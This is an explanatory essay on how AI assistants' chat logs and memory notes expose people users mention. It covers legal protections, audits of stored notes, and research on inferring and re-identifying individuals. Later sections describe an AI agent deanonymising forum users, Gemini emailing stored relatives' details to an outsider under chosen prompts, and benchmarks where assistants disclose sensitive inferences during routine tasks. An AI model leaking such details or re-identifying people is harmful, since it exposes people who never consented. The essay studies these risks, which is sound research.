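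NACDL tells defence lawyers that prompts are not materially different from search terms. The comparison helps only where courts protect search terms, and courts disagree about whether to do so. Colorado's supreme court recognised a privacy interest in Google searches in 2023, relying on the state's own constitution. *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (Kerr, 2025) reports that in Pennsylvania three of seven justices found no such right and there was no majority opinion. NACDL advises lawyers to challenge such adverse rulings again now that *Chatrie* has changed the law. A chat log may also be easier to protect in court than a search history, since it usually reveals much more about its author's thinking.

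This protection may be weaker for agents. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a panel of privacy lawyers held before the *Chatrie* ruling. The panel thought police should generally need a warrant for chats, but cautioned that a court might see less expectation of privacy if a user relied on several layers of agents or on other companies' plug-ins, because more organisations could then see the data. If courts took that view after *Chatrie*, the products that hold the most about other people, those connected to mailboxes and thousands of apps, would have the least protection. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, thinks *Chatrie* sharply limits the third-party doctrine, but does not think warrants alone give enough protection.

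### R. has no account

The main objection to this view is that all of these safeguards belong to the user. R. cannot open the memory summary, switch it off or delete a line from it. If the government asks OpenAI for the colleague's chats, the company's policy is to notify the colleague, with some exceptions. The policy does not mention the people a user discusses.

American constitutional law has the same gap. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), passengers objected to the search of a car they did not own. The Court held that Fourth Amendment rights are personal and nobody can assert them on another's behalf. Someone harmed only because police found damaging evidence in another person's property has not had their own rights violated. The Court applied this rule in *United States v. Payner* (1980) even though investigators had arranged for someone to take a banker's briefcase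 so they could photograph its contents. Prosecutors could still use the evidence it led to against one of the bank's customers.

Suppose investigators suspect R. of claiming sick pay dishonestly and read the colleague's chat log without a valid warrant. R. normally could not ask a court to exclude the chats, although the colleague could if charged. *Chatrie* is unlikely to change this, because the Supreme Court extended protection to records that a user "reasonably views as his own", and R. has never seen the colleague's log.

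A warrant rule still helps R. indirectly, because the police would need a judge's approval to search any of the chat log, including the parts about other people. But the colleague can remove that protection by agreeing to a search, as Price says most people do, and R. has no say in that decision.

American privacy statutes do little to fill the gap. California's consumer privacy law, one of the strongest, lets residents require a business to delete information it collected from them, but this right doesn't cover the remarks about R., which the company collected from somebody else.

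### What European law adds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the person the data are about, whoever supplied them, so in principle R. has rights against anyone who decides how and why to process R.'s data. The first obstacle to using them is the household exemption, which excludes what individuals do for purely personal or household activities.

The EU's Court of Justice has read this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden put up web pages about her fellow parish workers and mentioned that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The Court held that this was health information and that the exemption did not cover publishing it to anyone with an internet connection. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man whose family had suffered attacks fixed a camera to his house. The exemption did not cover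 the camera because it recorded the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite.

*Ryneš* also contains the best support in European law for the comparison with diaries and mailboxes. The Court accepted that writing letters and keeping an address book are purely personal activities even if they concern other people's private lives. Someone who privately asks an assistant about a brother's symptoms is doing much the same thing. R.'s colleague probably isn't, because the GDPR's preamble limits the exemption to activities with no connection to professional or commercial life, and the rota was for work. If the colleague was using the assistant on the employer's behalf, the employer may be responsible for the data.

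The exemption does not cover the company that runs the assistant. According to the same preamble, the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household processing. For users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI names its Irish subsidiary as the data controller, the party legally responsible for the data. A user may therefore be free to talk about a brother while the provider has legal duties to him.

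One of those duties is to inform him. A controller that obtains personal data from someone other than the person concerned must normally notify that person within a month. An exception applies if this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The controller must then protect the person's interests in other ways, such as by making the notice public. A provider could plausibly rely on this exception, because it may know the brother only as "my brother" and would have to find out who he was before writing to him. He would also learn from the letter that his sister had been discussing his health.

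R. can also request access to the data and, on certain grounds, its erasure. But a request has to identify the data, and R. doesn't know which colleague uses which assistant. Even if R. guessed correctly, the provider would have to confirm that the person asking was the R. in the notes, and the regulation does not require a controller to collect extra information solely to identify someone. The provider also could not simply hand over the colleague's conversations, because the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. These rights would be more useful to someone who had an unusual name and a copy of the chat.

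European law is strongest on the sensitive facts that a user's remarks about other people imply. The GDPR gives special protection to data about health, sexual orientation, religion and some other subjects, and generally forbids processing them unless a listed exception applies. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required certain people in publicly funded posts to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online. They could include the name of a spouse or partner, from which a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that the special protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, through comparison or deduction.

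This comes close to a legal rule against aggregation. If the notes about R. together reveal medical treatment, the provider may be processing health data, and the most obvious exception, explicit consent, would have to come from R. But the four remarks only raise a suspicion, whereas a partner's name makes sexual orientation close to certain. The Court narrowed that difference in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), when it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves. How probable an inference has to be is still open, and so is whether the rule covers a few stray remarks or only a fairly complete file.

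A defender of this view could reply that email providers store equally revealing messages about people who have no account, and nobody expects the providers to notify everyone named in a mailbox. This is a fair reply for the chat log, but it is weaker for memory because the provider's own software writes what is stored there.

Extending the controls to R. would be hard. A provider could let people request that its assistants keep no notes about them. But to honour R.'s request, it would need R.'s full name and enough other details to tell R. from everyone else with the same initial. It would then have to compare those details with the notes in every user's account, which is the search across accounts that a warrant rule is supposed to make difficult.

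## How much assistants store about the people users mention

An assistant's memory contains what the provider's software saves, which may differ a good deal from what users talk about. Four audits from 2026 examined stored memories. Only one counted the other people mentioned separately from the users themselves, and it found them in about one in seventeen notes.

### Notes that ChatGPT users donated

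Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied notes saved by ChatGPT, using data that 80 participants had obtained from OpenAI under their GDPR right of access and then donated. The participants came from a group of 300 paid volunteers, each with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026, *Bowling with ChatGPT*). The exported files mark where ChatGPT saved each note, so the researchers could match notes with the messages that led to them. They found 2,050 notes, from 65 of the 80 participants.

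Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "store" to see who had initiated the notes. Only 84 messages, or 4 percent, contained a request to save something. So the strong cues that OpenAI says this older feature relied on were seldom instructions, and the feature might have saved a passing remark about R. after all.

GPT-4o then labelled the notes using the GDPR's definitions, marking 28 percent as containing personal data and 7 percent as containing specially protected data. When two of the researchers labelled 100 notes by hand, their labels matched each other's 88 percent of the time but matched the model's only 74 percent of the time, so the 28 and 7 percent figures are approximate.

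Dash and colleagues report that names appeared in 41 percent of notes, which must mean 41 percent of the notes with personal data, or about 11 percent of all notes. They did not track whose names these were, so a user's own name counted the same as a colleague's. In one example, the named person seems to be a fictional character whose occupation the user had asked ChatGPT to change.

*What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, a blog post by Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University, is the only audit that separated information about users from information about other people. Garimella examined 12,112 notes from 766 of the roughly 1,200 users who had donated their ChatGPT data. GPT-5 labelled each note in nine ways, including whether it contained identifying information about a real person other than the user.

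It found such information in 703 notes, or 5.8 percent. These notes belonged to 205 users, more than a quarter of the total. They recorded children's names and ages, spouses' employers, what colleagues thought of the user, how former partners had behaved and what doctors had recommended. About 65 percent of all notes held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Only 0.6 percent showed any sign that the user had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save them.

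Garimella calls the audit a first pass. It took a few hours and cost less than ten dollars, and he warns that the results may not be fully correct. Labelling errors matter more when a category is rare. Suppose GPT-5 caught 90 percent of the notes that identified someone else but also wrongly flagged 3 percent of the rest. The true share would then be about 3.2 percent instead of the measured 5.8 percent. If it missed half of such notes and wrongly flagged none, the true share would be 11.6 percent.

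The definition could also leave out people in R.'s position. GPT-5 might reasonably have skipped a note that a colleague can't work late shifts, because it wouldn't identify anyone to a stranger, even though anyone in the same office would know who it was about.

Neither group of donors is a random sample of users. Dash and colleagues' participants came mainly from the United States and Europe, and 58 of the 80 were men. Garimella's included people from India, Brazil and Pakistan. Donors tend to be comfortable with technology, and the activity requirement in the first study favoured heavy users, who give an assistant more to store. But people whose chats are full of other people's secrets may be less willing to donate them. These biases have opposite effects, and neither study can show which is larger.

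### Health information in memory and in the log

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) compared the health information in assistants' notes with the conversations the notes came from. They used 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They grouped the notes by conversation, which produced 7,051 groups from 766 users. Garimella's audit also had 766 users, and the donors appear to be the same people, so the two audits do not independently confirm each other.

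Llama 3.3, a model the researchers could run on their own machines, assigned each conversation and each group of notes a category of health information and a risk score from 1 to 5. Based on the categories, 21 percent of conversations and 41 percent of the groups of notes contained health information. The difference suggests that memory concentrates health information, but the risk scores do not support that conclusion.

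| | Conversations | Groups of notes |
|---|---|---|
| Health information, by category | 21.3% | 41.1% |
| Health information, by risk score (2 or higher) | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| High or extreme risk (4 or 5) | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health disclosures | 16.0% | 4.3% |
| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health disclosures | 8.1% | 4.7% |

The model gave 82 percent of the groups of notes a score of 1, meaning they contained no personal health data, so 41 percent of them can't also have contained health information. The discrepancy probably comes from a category for age, gender or occupation given as background to a medical question, which made up 62 percent of the supposed health disclosures in memory. A note that someone is a 30-year-old teacher could easily be put in that category. By risk score, health information was slightly less common in memory than in conversations.

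Zaman and Hoque also conclude that memory selectively turns passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. Their examples, such as a note that a user "experiences a persistent dry cough", show how this could happen. But symptoms made up a much smaller share of health disclosures in memory than in the log, so most passing symptoms probably never became notes.

The audit did not count the people users mentioned, and its instructions could hide them. The model had to treat any symptom, drug or test result as the user's own unless the user explicitly said they were asking for someone else. If R.'s colleague mentioned R.'s medication while planning a rota, the model would probably have recorded it as the colleague's. Two researchers checked 200 of the model's decisions and found 94 percent correct, but they judged correctness by the same instructions.

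### Details in pasted text

Donated data show what ChatGPT saved from real conversations. For FORGETMENOT, Jarin and colleagues ran a less realistic but more controlled test. They invented two users with 83 personal attributes each, such as a medical condition or a home address, and revealed these to five assistants in ordinary chats or in pasted text with phrases such as "save this". They then deleted the chat log and checked what remained by opening the visible memory and asking about each attribute directly.

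ChatGPT still had 81 percent of the attributes after ordinary chats and 84 percent after pasted text. The figures were 40 and 65 percent for Copilot, 34 and 45 percent for Gemini, and 31 and 47 percent for Claude. The averages imply that storage fell in the fifth assistant, the companion app Replika, so phrases of this kind do not always lead an assistant to save more.

Jarin and colleagues did not count people mentioned separately either, but some attributes concerned relatives, including family members' names and a mother's maiden name. ChatGPT stored 86 percent of the attributes in the family category after ordinary chats. The test does not show whether an assistant would ignore a pasted remark about R because it is not about the user, or save it because it helps to explain the user's week.

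### What changes between the log and the notes

In the donated data, the notes are much shorter than the chat log. In Dash and colleagues' study, 2,050 notes came from conversations containing 22,971 user messages. Users in Garimella's study averaged about 16 notes each, while the median user in Zaman and Hoque's study had sent 427 messages. Garimella points out that someone who wanted a quick impression of a user's life would choose the notes over the chats. The same is true of someone curious about the user's family or colleagues.

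The notes also record only part of what users write, and may favour details about other people. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used Llama 3.3 to label 1.24 million messages from the same pool of donors. They found personal information in 34.5 percent of the messages and put about 4 percent of those, or 1.4 percent of all messages, under family life and relationships. Garimella found family details in 3.7 percent of notes. The comparison is rough because a different model labelled the notes and because each message received only one category, so a message about a job that also mentioned a wife might count only under work. Like most of the audits, this study had no category for people mentioned.

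In an earlier study of chat logs, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) read 200 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared through a browser extension, and labelled identifying details as belonging to the user, to others or to both. Users commonly disclosed other people's details when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients. One user pasted an email exchange about a housing complaint, including a staff member's name, email address and phone number. But the researchers deliberately oversampled conversations with many identifying details, so even an exact count from their sample would not show how common such disclosure is among users in general.

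Assistants also reword what they choose to store. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o judge how well each note followed from what the user had said. It rated 77 percent of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported, although some of that 9 percent came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. One user who asked for bands like Nirvana got a note saying that they liked Nirvana. A similar inference could turn R.'s request for a desk near the lifts into a note that R. has difficulty with stairs. The colleague might read the note and correct it, but R. would never see it.

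Saved notes are used in later chats more routinely than the log is, so a detail about R.'s Thursdays that came up because of a rota could influence advice about travel or promotions. Notes can also lose their context, because they can remain after their chats are deleted. If the colleague had written "I'm only guessing, but R. may be seeing a doctor" and later deleted that chat, the remaining note could read "R. may be seeing a doctor", and nobody could check it against the original.

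All three audits of donated data cover only saved notes, not what ChatGPT's background process had gathered about R. or anyone else. The figures therefore probably understate what ChatGPT could use at the time. They also can't be applied to the system OpenAI introduced in June 2026, which may store more or less about other people.

### Two readings of the same figures

The 5.8 percent figure would not reassure someone worried about accumulation, because it is a share of notes. The number of notes about R. is what matters to R., and it can keep growing for as long as the colleague uses the assistant. Zaman and Garimella found that the first half of a donor's history contained, on average, 52 percent of the messages with personal information, so people did not become much more reserved over time.

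Notes about a user can also expose the people close to them. Garimella imagines three notes: the user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP, and has a wife, Maria, who is pregnant with their second child. He thinks two LinkedIn searches would probably be enough to find the user. They would also lead to Maria, whose pregnancy is in the notes although she may never have used ChatGPT. Among 577 users with at least three notes, GPT-5 rated the risk of re-identification (someone working out whose notes they are) as medium for 83 percent and high for only 13 people. Nobody tested these estimates by trying to find the users.

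Defenders of memory could point out that the other 94 percent of notes identify nobody but the user. Many of the rest may contain only a child's name and age, which help an assistant suggest a birthday present. Storing a person's name does not in itself harm them. Garimella does not report how many of the 703 notes contained something sensitive about the other person, so the figure can't be read as a count of people at risk. The log also contains most of what is in the notes and far more, so someone who broke into the account would learn a great deal even without the notes.

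This defender should worry more about whether users can see and control what an assistant stores. After ordinary chats in Jarin and colleagues' test, asking about attributes one by one revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of them than the visible memory did. Users cannot correct or delete a note about R. if they do not know it exists. When given access to email, Gemini also sent stored details, including the names of the invented users' relatives, to an outside recipient in 32 percent of attempts. The researchers chose prompts to cause these leaks and tried this only with Gemini, so the result shows that such leaks are possible but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

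The two sides also disagree about what it means that users ask for very few notes. The three audits of donated data put explicit requests at 0.6 to 4.6 percent, depending on the method used to identify them. People worried about accumulation take this to mean that nobody decided R.'s absences were worth keeping. Defenders take it to mean that the feature works, because users who had to approve every note would soon stop bothering. The figures can't settle this disagreement because both sides can accept them. They also leave open whether the stored details would support a sensitive conclusion and whether filters on what an assistant saves would help.

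### How many details about each person?

It would be easier to choose between the two readings if anyone knew how the details were distributed among the people mentioned. Garimella's 703 notes average about 3.4 for each of the 205 users who had any. A user with four such notes might have one each about a son, a manager, a dentist and a neighbour, or all four might be about R. Both cases add four to the total, but only in the second could someone combine the notes to learn more about one person.

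To measure how much assistants store about the people users mention, researchers would have to list the people in each user's notes and count the separate details about each one, then do the same for the log. An average would not be enough, because most people might appear once while a few, probably partners, parents and close colleagues, appear dozens of times. The researchers would also have to recognise that "R.", "my colleague" and "the person who can't do Thursdays" are the same person. Zaman and Hoque's donation system replaced names with generic placeholders, which protects people but would make this matching harder. Giving each person a consistent false name would keep the matches without revealing who they were.

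Consent is harder to solve because donors can agree to let researchers read about their own lives, but this study would be about other people, who had not agreed to anything. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on privacy that depends on more than one person, tests how well models understand the problem, but not how much they have stored about anyone. Zaman and Hoque report that, as far as they know, ChatGPT's current data export no longer includes the notes, so researchers may need OpenAI's help to repeat even the existing audits.

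A count from one account would show whether four remarks about one colleague are typical for a user's log, but it would not include what several colleagues had each told their own assistants about R.

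## Whether harmless details can be combined into a sensitive conclusion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the probability that R. has an illness, given the notes about R. The calculation requires two things: how common the illness is, and how much more often each remark is true of people who have it than of people who don't. Even a complete count of the notes would not be enough to work out that probability.

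### How the four remarks add up

Suppose 2 percent of office workers are having regular medical treatment, or odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that they are three times as likely as other workers to have stopped taking late shifts, five times as likely to be away every second Thursday, twice as likely to ask for a desk near the lifts and twice as likely to decline a work trip. Statisticians call these multiples likelihood ratios. If the details are independent, each one known about a worker multiplies the odds that the worker is in treatment by its likelihood ratio.

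| Remark about R. | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Chance of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Has stopped taking late shifts | 3 | 3 to 49 | 6% |
| Is away every second Thursday | 5 | 15 to 49 | 23% |
| Asked for a desk near the lifts | 2 | 30 to 49 | 38% |
| Declined a work trip | 2 | 60 to 49 | 55% |

These numbers are invented, like the ones used to answer Judge Sentelle, and the real ones are unknown. The strongest remark, about the Thursdays, would by itself raise the chance to only 9 percent.

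Multiplying the weights works only if the remarks are independent, meaning that among people in treatment, and likewise among everyone else, someone who fits one remark is no more likely to fit the next. Childcare would break this assumption. A parent who has to be home in the evening will miss late shifts and turn down overnight trips for the same reason, so the trip adds no evidence beyond the shifts. If those two remarks together count as 3 instead of 6, the odds end at 30 to 49, or about 38 percent. If R. also looks after the child every second Thursday, three of the four remarks have the same cause. Counting the three together as 5, the weight of the strongest, lowers the probability to about 17 percent.

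The calculation should also include remarks that point the other way. Someone who searched the log for signs of illness would find the four remarks but might miss one about R. training for a marathon. If people in treatment are only a third as likely as others to be doing that, the original 55 percent falls to 29 percent. Someone who shares an office with R. may well know about the child and the marathon, and would then be less suspicious than a stranger who has read only the four remarks.

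### What database theory proves

Computer scientists faced the same problem decades before chat assistants, in databases meant to publish totals without revealing anything about individuals. In the late 1970s, Dorothy Denning and colleagues studied databases that block questions about very small groups and showed that this restriction is easy to get around.

Suppose a staff database will not disclose how many sick days R. took. Someone asks for the total taken by R. and everyone on the ground floor, then for the total taken by R. and everyone on the other floors. The answers are 480 and 544, which add up to 1,024, but the whole staff took only 1,000. The two groups count R. twice and everyone else once, so R. took the extra 24 days. Neither question looks sensitive, because each covers a large group. Denning called the added group a tracker and showed that nearly every such database contains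 one. Anyone who filters remarks about R. separately makes the same mistake as the database's designer, because answers that are harmless on their own can reveal the secret when combined.

In the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's medical record in hospital data published without names. The data, released by the insurer for state employees, still included each patient's birth date, sex and postcode. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, which gave the same three details next to each name, and used it to identify his record. She later estimated that these details single out 87 percent of Americans. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as the starting point for research on re-identification.

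Many people share a given birth date, sex or postcode, but few share all three. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 58,400 combinations. If a postcode has 10,000 residents spread evenly over those combinations, about 84 percent of them share theirs with nobody else in the postcode.

In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov extended the attack to film ratings, which nobody had thought of as identifying. Netflix had published ratings by about half a million subscribers with the names removed, and they matched some of these subscribers to public profiles on the film site IMDb. A handful of ratings was enough, even if some were wrong or the dates were slightly off. Obscure films helped most, since a rating for a blockbuster fits hundreds of thousands of people. Similarly, the remark about alternate Thursdays helps identify R. more than the one about the desk near the lifts, because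 it fits fewer people.

One possible repair is to publish slightly wrong answers. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors do not help if the database answers enough questions. Their database has one yes or no for each person, such as whether that person is in treatment. It will say how many people in any chosen group have a yes, with an error of at most E. The simplest version of their proof runs as follows:

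1. An attacker asks about every possible group, then writes down any list of yeses and noes that fits all the answers.
2. Consider the people whom the list marks yes but the database marks no. The true count for this group is zero, while the list's count is the size of the group.
3. Both counts are within E of the same published answer, so the group has at most 2E members.
4. The same reasoning applies to people whom the list wrongly marks no. The attacker is therefore wrong about at most 4E people.

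For a staff of 1,000 and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 people right. Nobody could in practice ask about every possible group within a staff that size, but Dinur and Nissim also showed that a manageable number of random questions is enough if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, about 32 here.

Differential privacy, which Nissim and others introduced in 2006, starts from this result. It adds random noise to each answer and limits how much any one person's record can affect the outcome. Changing R.'s record can multiply the probability of any given result by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, where ε measures the privacy loss from that answer, so the likelihood ratio can be no higher than e<sup>ε</sup>. When the database answers another question with fresh noise, the limits multiply, so the values of ε add. Four answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a total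 ε of 0.4 and can raise a 2 percent suspicion to no more than about 3 percent. Forty such answers have a total ε of 4, which allows a likelihood ratio of almost 55, nearly as high as the 60 in R.'s case.

Privacy losses therefore add up even when each is tiny, and a database owner can set a limit on the total loss and stop answering when it is reached. An assistant's memory has no such limit. The user states exactly which Thursdays R. is away, and adding noise to those dates would ruin the rota. However, the theorems do not prove that R.'s secret has been revealed, because an attacker needs a great many answers to reconstruct a database and R.'s colleague has made only four remarks.

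### What a person's contacts reveal

Sweeney and Narayanan worked with records that people had generated themselves by going to hospital or rating films, but R. told the assistant nothing. Research on social networks is closer to R.'s situation because it covers what a company can learn about people from their acquaintances.

A shadow profile is a profile of someone who never joined a service, built from what its users supply. In 2017, David Garcia used archived data from the defunct social network Friendster to test whether such profiles were possible. He went back through the network's growth and tried to predict the sexual orientation and relationship status of people outside it from the data and contact lists of users who had already joined. The predictions were more accurate than chance, and they improved as the network grew and more users shared their contact lists. A person's privacy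 therefore depended on whether other people joined and what they shared.

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, measured how much the posts of a person's contacts reveal about that person. They collected almost 31 million Twitter posts from 927 people and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most. They then estimated how often an ideal program could predict a person's next word. It could be right about 53 percent of the time using the person's own earlier posts, and just as often using only the posts of eight or nine contacts.

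The researchers estimated that predictive accuracy would level off at about 61 percent with an unlimited number of contacts, compared with 64 percent if the program also had the person's own posts. They concluded that a platform could keep about 95 percent of its potential predictive accuracy after someone deletes their account.

The 95 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because much of the next word's predictability comes from ordinary English and the day's news. Bagrow and colleagues checked for this by replacing the contacts' posts with posts by strangers, and the limit was still 51 percent. By the same arithmetic, strangers' posts provide 80 percent of the achievable accuracy. Using posts by the person's actual contacts raises the limit from 51 to 61 percent, a real but modest gain. The study also predicted words, not illnesses, and a platform might be good at guessing someone's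 vocabulary without learning anything the person would mind it knowing.

Contacts who often wrote to the person revealed more than those who rarely did, and those with many ties of their own revealed less. When the researchers already had the person's own posts, adding the single closest contact improved predictions by only 1.9 percent. R.'s colleague is one contact, so these results would matter more if a provider could combine the accounts of everyone who works with R.

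Shadow profiles also work differently from remarks in a chat. Garcia's predictions relied on friends tending to resemble one another. That tendency would be of little use for finding out who has hospital appointments, because R. can be ill when R.'s friends are not. In a chat log, the colleague describes R.'s week directly, which can reveal much more per contact than resemblance does, including facts that R.'s friends do not share.

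### Inference by language models

Until recently, drawing conclusions from loose remarks took either structured data or a patient reader, but in 2024 Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models can do it from ordinary text. They gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. In one example, a user complained about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model placed the user in Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre. The comment did not mention a city, and the user probably did not think it revealed one.

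Most people are bad at noticing such clues. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) gave 240 Americans short texts from which a model could infer one of eight attributes, and asked which ones it could infer. Participants did only slightly better than chance. When the researchers revealed the answer and asked them to rewrite the text to hide it, they succeeded 28 percent of the time. They mostly paraphrased, which was the least effective approach because the clue usually survived. Making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better, and ChatGPT's rewrites were more effective than the participants'.

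The participants had an advantage over R.'s colleague because they knew they were looking for clues. The colleague is thinking about a rota and has no particular reason to ask what the Thursdays imply. Each survey text was also complete in itself, whereas the colleague would have to remember three other chats to see the problem.

The survey's stated reason for using invented texts was that the available collections of real chats did not include the true facts about their writers. Zaman and Garimella have since partly filled this gap with data from 212 Indian donors who also answered questions about themselves. They compared the donors' ChatGPT logs with their search and viewing histories, and scored predictions with a weighted F<sub>1</sub>, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and mistaken answers.

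| Attribute | Best source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | ChatGPT log | 0.54 |
| Education | ChatGPT log | 0.78 |
| Voting preference | ChatGPT log | 0.52 |
| Gender | Google searches | 0.90 |
| Religion | YouTube searches | 0.83 |
| Income | Google searches | 0.62 |

The chat log was the best source for some attributes, but other sources were revealing too. Zaman and Garimella suggest that searches are more focused, while chats spread personal clues over many topics but give more context. Scores of 0.52 and 0.54 also mean many mistakes. The attributes all belonged to the donors, who are the main subject of their own logs. A log contains far less information about someone who appears in it four times.

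### Re-identification at scale

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models can also identify an anonymous writer. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, summarised their posts and removed anything that identified them directly. The summaries could still include employers, interests and the names of people they were connected to. An agent with web search then named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

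The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists described how they use AI. The agent gave names for 11 of the 33 scientists who talked about their past research, and the researchers judged nine of these to be right, though they could not be certain. The scientists had mentioned the identifying details to an AI interviewer, much as they might to an assistant.

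For larger searches, the researchers built a system that extracts clues from each person's posts and finds similar profiles among thousands. A model then chooses the best match, and the system estimates how reliable that match is. When set so that 99 percent of its matches were correct, the system linked 45.1 percent of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right Hacker News account out of about 89,000. An adaptation of the Netflix method linked 0.1 percent.

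One of their experiments tested the effect of accumulation. They split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two sets, one from a general film forum and one from more specialised forums, and tried to match each user's two sets using only opinions about films. At a setting where nine in ten matches were correct, the system found 3.1 percent of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had discussed ten or more. No single opinion about a film is sensitive, and only the amount of content differed between these groups.

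The tests probably overstate the danger to people who try to stay anonymous, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide. They argue that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, only far more cheaply, and conclude that anonymous accounts no longer have "practical obscurity." The Supreme Court had used that phrase for Charles Medico's scattered criminal records.

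R. is easier to identify than a forum user because the colleague writes R.'s name or initial, which anyone who can open the account can see. Even if the provider replaced names with "a colleague", a reader who knew the user's employer would have to search only a few dozen people instead of 89,000, and the alternate Thursdays would probably be enough to identify R.

### When an assistant combines the details itself

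In the tests described so far, somebody wanted an answer and asked a model for it. An assistant might also combine details unasked, in the course of a routine task. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, built a benchmark for this called TOP-Bench. They set three conditions for a harmful combination:

1. The conclusion is sensitive.
2. No single source supports it.
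3. Two or more sources together do support it, with high confidence.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, the calendar shows a lunch, the address book identifies the lunch companion as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete clauses are valid. The assistant sends the manager a report that mentions a possible job search. One of the four clues, the recruiter's job, is information about someone else that the user had saved.

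The four remarks about R. meet the first two conditions but perhaps not the third, because even the most generous calculation gives only 55 percent. TOP-Bench tests cases with much stronger evidence. It builds each case by starting with a sensitive conclusion and dividing it into two to five clues. It hides each clue in a tool's output alongside something the task requires, so a model that does the task will read them all.

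On average, six models completed 98.0 percent of the 1,000 tasks and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6 percent. Each model revealed it in at least 86 percent. Leakage rose with the number of clues, from 78.7 percent with two to 93.4 percent with five. When four of the models could reason before answering, their leakage fell from 89.4 to 81.4 percent. In another 11 percent of those responses, the conclusion appeared in the written reasoning but not in the answer, so checking only the answer would miss it.

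The MemJoin benchmark, from *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), spreads the clues over several conversations, which makes it more like four months of chats about an office. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a later session, a directory entry shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the user later asks for a packing list, the assistant could reply with one for the counselling session.

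MemJoin has 288 invented cases, each checked by three models. All three had to agree that no single session revealed the secret, and at least two had to work it out from the whole history. The researchers then tested six memory systems, using the same small model to write the answers and telling it not to volunteer private facts. They counted a case as disclosed if at least two of three answers stated the full secret and linked it to the right person. This happened in 5.9 to 13.9 percent of cases when the model received notes from memory, in 22.9 percent when it received the full text of the earlier sessions, and never when it received no history.

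By this measure, the chat log was more dangerous than the memory notes drawn from it, partly because some memory systems had dropped one of the clues or failed to retrieve it. But with every system, the model revealed at least one secret from the notes that it had not revealed from the full log, and with one system it revealed 15 such secrets. Rewriting and linking notes can evidently make a connection easier to see.

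Yang and colleagues also tested how much disclosure depends on the names and codes that link records. They replaced those that appeared in several records with a different label each time, and left the service, place and date readable. In 207 cases where all three stayed visible, disclosure fell from 16.4 to 7.7 percent with one memory system and from 15.0 to 1.9 percent with another. The facts remained, but it was harder for the model to connect them to one person. For R., the initial that recurs in all four remarks matters as much as their content.

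The gap between 88.6 percent and 5.9 percent comes largely from test design. TOP-Bench requires the model to use every source that contains a clue, while in MemJoin the tasks do not need the secret and the model is told to be discreet. The tests also used different models and different definitions of a leak. Qiao and colleagues warn that TOP-Bench does not estimate how often such leaks occur in real use, and neither does MemJoin. The two benchmarks show that assistants can combine harmless details into a sensitive conclusion during ordinary work, and that how often they do so depends heavily on what the task makes them read.

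Both also count only secrets that the assistant states or clearly implies. Huang and colleagues found that a recipient can often guess a condition from requests that never name it, so an assistant may pass on details that let the reader infer the secret.

### Confident and wrong

The calculation for R. gives a probability of 55 percent, so even on its generous assumptions the conclusion is wrong almost half the time. For example, imagine a group of 10,000 office workers, of whom 200 are in treatment. If all four remarks are true of 30 percent of the people in treatment and 0.5 percent of the rest, the combined likelihood ratio is again 60, and the remarks describe 60 people in treatment and 49 who are not. An assistant that treated the pattern as proof would attribute an illness to all 109.

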